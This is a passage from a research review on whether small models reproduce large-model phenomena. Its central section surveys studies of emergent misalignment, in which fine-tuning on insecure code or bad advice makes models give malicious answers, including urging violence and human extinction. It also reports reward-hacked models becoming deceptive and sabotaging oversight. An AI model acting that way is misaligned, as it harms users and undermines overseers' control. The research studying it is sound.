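The theorem concerns plain gradient descent on all weights, so findings from two other groups would limit its relevance. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B only when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights, and kept the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that Adam produced the effect in settings where plain gradient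 descent did not. Tang and colleagues then obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent on all weights, using a much higher learning rate. Neither LoRA nor Adam is therefore necessary in general, though larger models may still behave differently.

Blank and colleagues also give a more specific account for language models, in which telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its residual stream, and the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four of the 16 animals they tried in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the teacher's vector directly did not make the model name the animal, and those preferences did not transfer through numbers either.

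### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models learned these facts but could not correctly answer who composed Abyssal Melodies. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people, naming a celebrity's parent correctly 79 per cent of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models can reverse a fact that is in their prompt, so the difficulty lies in how training stores facts.

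In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies. The models could recall a person's details from the name, but could almost never recall the name from the details unless the biographies had given the details first. The problem therefore isn't limited to fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*, explain it with very simple models. Suppose a model scores token $y$ after token $x$ as $e_y^{\top}We_x$. One training step on "A B" changes $W$ by

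$$\Delta W=\eta\,(e_B-p)\,e_A^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model predicted after A. The score of A after B then changes by

$$e_A^{\top}\Delta W\,e_B=\eta\,\bigl(e_A\cdot(e_B-p)\bigr)(e_A\cdot e_B),$$

which is zero if the vectors of A and B are at right angles. The step changes what the model predicts after A and leaves its predictions after B alone.

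This suggests that training in both directions should help. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it supplied the next line and the previous line about equally well, whereas GPT-4o got the next line right about 83 per cent of the time and the previous line about 34 per cent.

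GPT-4o is now an old model, so we can't infer from its score how often current models fail. Most of them still learn by predicting the next token, so a fact that appears in only one order should remain hard to recall in the other. But a model that reasons before answering can generate candidate answers and check each one in the order it learned, and it may also be able to search the web. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the underlying problem is gone.

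### Several mechanisms from one data process

Rohweder and colleagues trace induction heads and function vectors to hidden levels in text. They also tried to obtain the *Hydra effect* from those levels. In this mechanism, later parts of a network compensate when researchers switch off an earlier one.

In their simplest dataset, each sequence has a hidden topic and several segments, each with its own hidden subtopic. Most tokens depend only on the subtopic, but the last token of a segment also depends on the topic, so earlier segments help to predict it. The control data have similar token statistics but no topic. All three mechanisms were much stronger in models trained on the hierarchical data, although the Hydra effect was clear only when the researchers switched off single heads, not whole layers. To save computation, they left function vectors out of their comparison with OLMo-1B, so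 they checked only the other two mechanisms against natural text.

One objection is that the designer can build the answer into the data. Rohweder and colleagues discarded any version of the hierarchical data in which earlier segments hardly helped to predict the last token, and generated new versions until the segments did help. They designed the control data so that earlier segments are useless, so it is not very surprising that mechanisms for combining distant clues develop only with the hierarchical data. The result shows that hierarchy can produce these mechanisms, but not that hierarchy is why natural text produces them.

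The objection applies less to results that the training data do not dictate. Noticing false statements helps a model predict Ravfogel and colleagues' data, but the model doesn't have to represent truth along a single direction or develop that representation long after memorising the facts. The student's inputs were random noise, which contains no digits, so nobody could have built digit recognition into them. In the reversal experiments, a network could have stored each fact in a form that works both ways and fit the training data equally well.

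## Emergent misalignment in small models

Fine-tuning sometimes changes much more than the behaviour it targets. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The requests did not ask for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team found it by accident and that the experts the team surveyed before publication had not expected it.

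Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats this comparison as defining the phenomenon, because the code is nearly identical and only the implied intent differs.

Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they chose after seeing that the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, but many later studies use the eight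 questions.

### A smaller and cleaner version

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o's activations, so other researchers needed a model with public weights. The best candidate from the original experiments was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. The ordinary chat model of the same size did not become misaligned.

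In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad advice. Their three datasets pair harmless questions with harmful answers about medicine, extreme sports or personal finance. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and every dataset made all nine misaligned. The table gives results on the eight selected questions.

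| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 6% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad advice | 18–39% | Over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, best result | Bad advice | 40% | 99% |
| Llama 1B | Bad advice | Up to 9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-1 adapter | Bad advice | 9.5–21.5% | Over 99.5% |

Most of the misaligned answers were not about the training topic. For the model trained on extreme sports, 90 per cent of the misaligned answers were unrelated to sport. The finance results are harder to judge, because some of the eight questions, such as one about making a quick buck, invite answers about money. The Gemma models were noticeably harder to misalign than the others.

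These models were mostly trained with LoRA adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. That restriction might force a model to change in a crude, general way. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests this idea. Misalignment was highest at intermediate adapter ranks of around 50 and fell at higher ones, as the idea predicts. But only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Turner and colleagues found stronger evidence against the idea. When they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, up to 36 per cent of its answers were misaligned, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

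### Reading the change off a single adapter

What a LoRA adapter adds to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two much smaller matrices, which at rank 1 are just two vectors, $b$ and $a$. Turner and colleagues trained one such adapter in layer 24 of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B, on the matrix that leads from the feed-forward neurons back to the residual stream. If $h$ contains the activations of those neurons, the feed-forward part now outputs

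$$(W+s\,b\,a^{\top})\,h=Wh+s\,(a\cdot h)\,b,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter acts on each token, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector $b$. Everything that fine-tuning changed in this layer therefore lies along one direction of the residual stream, and a researcher can read that direction directly from the trained weights. With the usual setup, which puts adapters of rank 32 on many matrices in every layer, the change would be spread over a great many directions.

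The single adapter doesn't explain what the later layers do with the added vector, but it makes training easier to follow because researchers only have to track two vectors. Turner and colleagues reported that the direction turned abruptly during training and connected this turn with the onset of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the finance data in *An Emergent Mirage*. They also saw a sudden turn, at about step 200, but misalignment did not rise at the same time. When they switched between good and bad advice in later phases of training, the direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

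### A direction that several models share

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, looked for a common direction in models fine-tuned on different topics. Their simplified model had rank-1 adapters in nine layers. A direction can also be extracted from models with ordinary adapters, by averaging the residual stream over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones:

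$$v=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

The directions from different models had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing one model's direction from another model's activations also suppressed misalignment in the second model, so the direction helps cause misalignment and doesn't just correlate with it. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports similar agreement between the weight changes.

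In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of the three advice datasets. For each of 368 heads, they copied the fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, whereas picking each top five at random would give about 0.001 shared heads on average.

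They then restored the original outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the finance model and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports model. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, the rates were 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across models. However, these rates come from only nine questions with 16 answers each, and all three models started from the same weights and were fine-tuned on similar data. Other heads and the feed-forward layers must also contribute, especially in the medical model.

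Neither result includes a model trained on insecure code, the data that first revealed the effect. Li and colleagues tested one using Olmo 3.1 32B. The directions from its medical and financial versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were almost orthogonal, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent. The shared direction therefore seems to represent something that bad-advice models have in common, not misalignment in general.

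### Why models learn the general behaviour

A shared direction does not explain why models become broadly malicious when they could fit the medical data by giving bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) first showed that this narrow solution exists. They added a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the fine-tuned model's behaviour close to the original model's. Models trained with this penalty learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned.

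The general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one, was less sensitive to small disturbances, and had a greater influence on predictions for pretraining text. These results suggest that training finds the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable. It may have these advantages because a model already uses a broad distinction between harmful and harmless text, whereas "harmful only in medicine" needs an additional condition.

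In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the finance data with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of its current solution. Misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell, and no schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model that fitted the data equally well. This supports the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, at least for LoRA training on this dataset.

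### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI had access to the internals of GPT-4o, the model that first showed emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misaligned answers.

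Of the ten features with strong effects, the strongest responds to toxic speech from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but that character also behaves badly in other situations.

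This explanation has unusually good support from experiments on a full-size model. The toxic feature's activity separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although measured misalignment was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Similar misalignment arose when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it any. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona.

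Researchers' expectations can bias a search for personas. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows a similar procedure, but selects its final features by hand, favouring those described as harmful, manipulative or mocking. Wang and colleagues tested each candidate's effects before interpreting it, which makes their result more convincing.

Nadaf tested the idea in Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in the residual stream gave a small set of directions that were similar across four topics, including code. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to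 the original model produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, so the model had directions that could make it malicious before it was trained on bad data. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this experiment doesn't show that learning the narrow task causes broader misalignment through these directions.

Li and colleagues doubt that the model simply adopts an evil persona. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its activations on the fine-tuning questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A persona should be less sensitive to the question. When they instead prompted four models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. The individual correlations ranged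 from −0.66 to +0.69, however, so prompted personas do not behave uniformly. The result counts against a complete switch of character, but it is consistent with a persona that some questions evoke more strongly than others.

### Insecure code mostly fails in smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families, with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds. The secure code provides a baseline, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's alignment. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

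Schreiber and Goldstein had the models complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only two open models were significantly more misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code: DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed the effect with one seed. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the strength of the effect correlated with model size at 0.67. Owain Evans, a co-author of the original study, also says that stronger models are more vulnerable, according to Qureshi's (2026) summary of his interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

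The correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate for the size of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, so their "size" could mean total or active parameters. The data still clearly show that insecure code does not reliably produce the effect in small models.

Checkpoints showed that the misalignment usually came late. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8, after about 1,000 examples, but was not measurably misaligned until later in the run, which lasted about 40 steps. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. "Overtraining" is a strong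 word here, because the whole run was a single pass through 5,400 examples.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, and early, on average after 39 per cent of the task progress. Stopping training before misalignment appeared never preserved 90 per cent of the task performance. So the finding that models become misaligned after learning the task holds for insecure code but not for the kind of data used in most small-model work. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about harm and safety.

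### Answer length and kinds of misalignment

Details of the datasets raise further doubts. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the recovered model misaligned again.

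This is a good reason to distrust claims that a brief correction works quickly and permanently. It doesn't show that answer length causes the misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar cure in GPT-4o, where 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers. It is unknown whether length played a part there. The cure may also be incomplete. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that after further training on harmless data, a model can appear aligned on general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

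A single percentage can also hide what kind of misalignment a model has. In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark that measures eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour in a share $r$ of its answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

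$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise from 20 to 40 per cent therefore scores 0.25. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight original questions, averaged over all eight models, but 0.18 on discrimination, a change the standard test would have missed. When two fine-tuned models had identical results on the eight questions, their largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce.

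Wang and colleagues had already noticed such differences in GPT-4o. Versions trained on code more often expressed a wish for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. So the term "emergent misalignment" may cover several effects with different causes.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation depends on much larger models. The two most recent models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. The Qwen model hardly changed, possibly because the adapters could modify attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

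### Whether the small models show the same effect

In a public exchange with Turner and Soligo, one critic argued that their small models had not reproduced the original finding. The critic noted that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on the 48 questions fixed in advance, 5.7 per cent before rounding, was about the same as the 5.2 per cent for a version fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The critic also argued that the new datasets made the task easier, because both training and testing consisted of people asking for advice in plain English, so the model only had to generalise from one kind of bad advice to another. On this view, misalignment spreads strongly within advice but only weakly from code to other subjects, and neither result should be called broad.

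Turner and Soligo replied that the dispute is largely about definitions. They use "domain" to mean a subject, and they consider it a big leap from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband. They also suggested that OpenAI's experiments with *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to cheat on its tasks, might be a better example of generalisation across domains. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. But it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, so this change is different from emergent misalignment, and narrower.

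Li and colleagues' experiments partly support the critic. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and did likewise with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. The format of the training data matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain everything, because much of the misalignment remained after the change. Domingues and colleagues also found shifts after excluding questions from the training domain, but hardly any shifts in models trained on good answers to the same prompts.

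The small models do reproduce one effect found in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and personal finance, and it became broadly misaligned every time. Research on how bad advice causes broad misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model is therefore about an effect that also occurs in a much larger one.

The case is much weaker for insecure code. Nadaf repeated the comparison with the security course in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the same code for educational purposes. The difference that defined the phenomenon in GPT-4o was absent and, if anything, reversed. The first step of training did push the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose, so there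 may be a trace of the effect that isn't visible in the answers.

The two kinds of data also seem more closely related in GPT-4o than in smaller models. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice, but in Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for the two were unrelated. The methods differ, so the models may be more alike than this suggests. Researchers could check by extracting both directions from DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights and reliably becomes misaligned when trained on insecure code. If the directions match there, the link between code and advice probably depends on size or model family, and studying small models trained on advice can't explain it.

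## How to tell that the small model shows the same phenomenon

Two networks can show the same curve for different reasons, so an explanation found in one may be wrong for the other. This problem affects every small-model reproduction and led to the dispute about emergent misalignment.

This can easily happen with loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training loss that often disappear. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), two early spikes in that model's training came from text with hardly any variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes other causes. Rounding errors in a fast implementation of attention can destabilise training after a delay. Numerical errors in the gradient of the loss can cause a series of abrupt spikes that researchers have seen mainly in networks that grok. One group looked for these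 spikes in GPT-style language models and found that the logits grew abnormally, but found no such spikes. Studying spikes in a grokking network might therefore reveal little about the spikes in a large language model.

### Five tests

Researchers can check a reproduction in five ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. *Matching measurements.* The effect has a similar strength in both models, or appears at a similar point in training or in the same parts of the network. Different causes can still produce the same measurements.
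2. *Continuity through intermediate sizes.* The effect changes gradually from the small model to the large one. Liu argues that if the two behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere in between, and that finding this point is the key to understanding the difference. But a smooth curve can hide a gradual change of cause.
3. *The same response to the same intervention.* A change that weakens the effect in one model also weakens it in the other. This rules out many explanations, but only if the intervention is specific. Lowering the learning rate calms most unstable training runs, whatever the cause.
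4. *A new prediction.* Researchers use small models to predict something that nobody has yet measured in the large one, and then measure it. A prediction that only extends a trend can come true even if the explanation of the trend is wrong.
5. *A remedy that transfers.* A fix developed in a small model also works in the large one. It may work for an unexpected reason, though, and without a comparison run nobody knows whether the large model would have had the problem at all.

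The order is only approximate, because a precise numerical prediction can be better evidence about a cause than a remedy that would help with almost any problem.

### Two training failures in small models

Training instabilities are a good case for these tests because researchers first saw them in very large models. Dehghani and colleagues trained an image model with 22 billion parameters and found that its attention logits, the scores that go into the softmax, became very large. A head with such scores puts nearly all its attention on a single token, and training fails. Chowdhery and colleagues reported a different failure in Google's language model PaLM, in which the output logits drifted far from the log probabilities.

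Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced both failures by raising the learning rate. They trained GPT-2-style models for 100,000 steps, on about 13 billion tokens of web text, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. To summarise how well a model copes with different rates, they defined its learning-rate sensitivity:

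$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\bigl[\min(\ell(\eta),\,\ell_0)-\ell^*\bigr].$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the final loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest final loss at any of the rates, and $\ell_0$ is the loss before training. With the paper's vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, $\ell_0$ is about $\ln 32{,}101\approx10.4$. If a model reaches a loss of 3.0 at five of the seven rates and diverges at the other two, its sensitivity is $2\times7.4/7\approx2.1$. A model that trained equally well at all seven would have a sensitivity of zero.

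Without any remedy, larger models diverged because of growing attention logits at lower learning rates than smaller ones did. The failure had seemed specific to large models because ordinary learning rates are too low to trigger it in small ones. Dehghani and colleagues had solved the problem by normalising queries and keys before computing the logits, and this worked in the small models too. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and adding layers raised it faster than widening them.

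The experiments also showed that the logits grew because queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. A logit is the product of a query and a key, so it quadruples when both double in length. Logits also grew in a model that replaced the softmax with a function applied to each score separately, so this failure, unlike attention sinks, isn't caused by the softmax.

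For the output logits $y_i$, the probabilities are $p_i=e^{y_i}/Z$ with $Z=\sum_j e^{y_j}$. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability, so the ordinary loss doesn't constrain their overall level. The logits became very negative towards the end of training in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1. Chowdhery and colleagues had added a small penalty, the z-loss, equal to $10^{-4}(\log Z)^2$. Since $y_i=\log p_i+\log Z$, this keeps the logits close to the log probabilities. The penalty also solved the problem in the small models. Weight decay also helped in the larger of these models.

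### Predicting a failure before it happens

Wortsman and colleagues then tried to predict when a larger model would fail. Every one of their runs with an attention logit above 10,000 had diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating model size to the largest logit in the first layer at step 2,000. The curve for a rate of 0.01 crossed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters, so they trained a model of that size without normalising queries and keys. It diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

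By itself, this confirms the trend but not its cause, since the curve might have continued in the same way whatever made the logits grow. The researchers therefore forced the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no layers. So large logits are harmful in themselves. However, the model in the prediction was much smaller than the 22-billion-parameter one and processed text instead of images.

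The same approach revealed a little-noticed problem. As models and learning rates grew, the gradients shrank until they were about as large as $\varepsilon$, the small constant in the divisor of Adam's update ($10^{-8}$ by default). When the two are equal, the update is only half as large as it should be. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, and raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. Too large an $\varepsilon$ may be why He and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model learned so slowly when they raised it to reduce outlier features. The 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, uses $10^{-20}$ for the weights it trains with Adam, though its developers don't give a reason.

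### What large training runs have reported since

Growing attention logits returned when developers replaced Adam with Muon, which makes better use of the same amount of text. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the largest logit soon passed 1,000 in a trial model with 53 billion parameters, of which 9 billion were active at a time. The Kimi team could not normalise the keys, because the model's compressed form of attention never computes them in full when it is in use. They developed QK-Clip instead. If $S_h$ is the largest logit of head $h$ in the current batch, QK-Clip rescales that head's query and key matrices after the update. In ordinary attention, this means

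$$W_q\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_q,\qquad W_k\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_k,\qquad \gamma_h=\min\left(1,\frac{100}{S_h}\right).$$

If a head's largest logit is 400, both matrices are halved and the logit returns to the limit of 100. The team then trained the full model, with about 1 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest logit stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30 per cent of training and then fell on its own. The remedy transferred to a model about twenty times as large, although the team did not train the full model without it for comparison.

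The size of the logits alone does not identify the failure, because a model that works normally can also have very large logits. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), the largest attention logit in one such model, the finished Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is about 4,800. The very large logits occur in fewer than 30 heads, all with attention sinks, and come from learned constants in those heads' queries and keys. These logits hardly grew during further training.

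Remedies also depend on the training recipe. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes models built like Olmo 3 7B, which normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, and the keys likewise. The attention logits still grew with Muon, but stopped growing when the developers normalised each head separately. In a layer with 32 heads of 128 entries each, separate normalisation limits every logit to $128/\sqrt{128}\approx11$, apart from learned constants. If the heads share one normalisation, a single head can take up nearly all of the vector's length, and its logits can reach $4{,}096/\sqrt{128}\approx362$. Wortsman and colleagues had already found in 2023 that separate normalisation worked better in small models trained with Adam. The developers of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, changed Muon itself to treat each head separately. Kimi (2026) credits this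 and several other changes with stable training, but does not report their separate effects.

Large models can still be unstable when their attention logits are under control. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that normalising queries and keys prevented exploding logits, so the developers did not need QK-Clip. Training still had loss spikes, which always came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. The developers stopped the spikes by limiting the size of activations in the feed-forward parts and by using slightly older weights to choose the experts for each token. They say they don't fully understand why these changes work. Wortsman and colleagues could not have found this problem in their small models, because the models had no experts and the study covered slow divergence, not sudden spikes.

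The K2-Horizon models, which have 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, are a good test of continuity. After a spike, the developers normally restarted from the latest checkpoint, but sometimes they rolled the run back to an earlier one. The number of rollbacks did not rise steadily with model size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 40 for the largest model, but in runs of 1.1 million steps each, the 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one, the 7-billion model 43 and the 32-billion model 13. The learning rate can't fully explain these differences, because it was highest for the stable 3.7-billion model. The data can't fully explain them either, because the 7-billion and 32-billion models trained on the same text in the same order. There was only one run per size, so the 7-billion model's high count may also be due to chance. The loss curves of these three models were almost identical after rescaling, so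 comparing them would not have revealed the difference in stability.

One loss spike in the largest model kept returning. When the developers restarted from a checkpoint about 40 steps before it, the loss jumped again at almost the same step in five of six attempts. When they went back 3,500 steps, training passed that point without a spike. An earlier study had found that the same text did not cause a spike when training resumed from a different checkpoint. Both results make sense if a spike requires a particular combination of text and weights, which would make it very hard to reproduce in a small model.

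Even the effect of an intervention can reverse with size. For the same models, the developers compared three mixtures of training data, and the one that did best at 1.5 billion parameters did worst in their projection for 32 billion. Mathematical text helps small models quickly, while web text becomes more useful as models grow.

### Thresholds that come from the metric

Sometimes a small model seems to lack an effect only because of how researchers measure the effect. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

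| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Suppose a test has 100 questions with long answers, and an answer counts only if every token is correct. A model with 60 per cent accuracy per token would usually get none or one right, and its developers might conclude that it lacks the ability. If accuracy per token rises steadily with model size, the test score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large language models are of this kind, and that the jumps largely disappear with a measure that gives partial credit.

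In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) make a similar point about grokking, which often looks dramatic in a plot of accuracy but much less so in a plot of loss. The threshold for outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters also disappeared when Dettmers and colleagues ordered their models by perplexity. The fixed cut-off in the standard score for emergent misalignment may hide early changes, since GPT-4o's toxic persona feature was already more active while the score was still zero.

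This helps small-model research because an effect may be measurable at sizes where the usual test doesn't detect it. However, a smooth measure isn't always the right one. Pythia's overall loss fell steadily while the model got worse at choosing between two names. In the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, scores on a broad knowledge test fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the loss. And the sudden improvement is real for a user who needs all ten digits of a number to be right.

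### Whether separate networks learn the same mechanism

All five tests would be of little use if every training run produced a different mechanism. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda examined this in small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. They described the networks' general algorithm, which represents each element as a matrix and combines elements by multiplying their matrices. But a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

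Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what stays the same across training runs. The method searches a layer's activations for a few directions that vary a lot and also strongly affect the output. These directions count as a core if the network can still do the task with them alone and performs at about chance without them.

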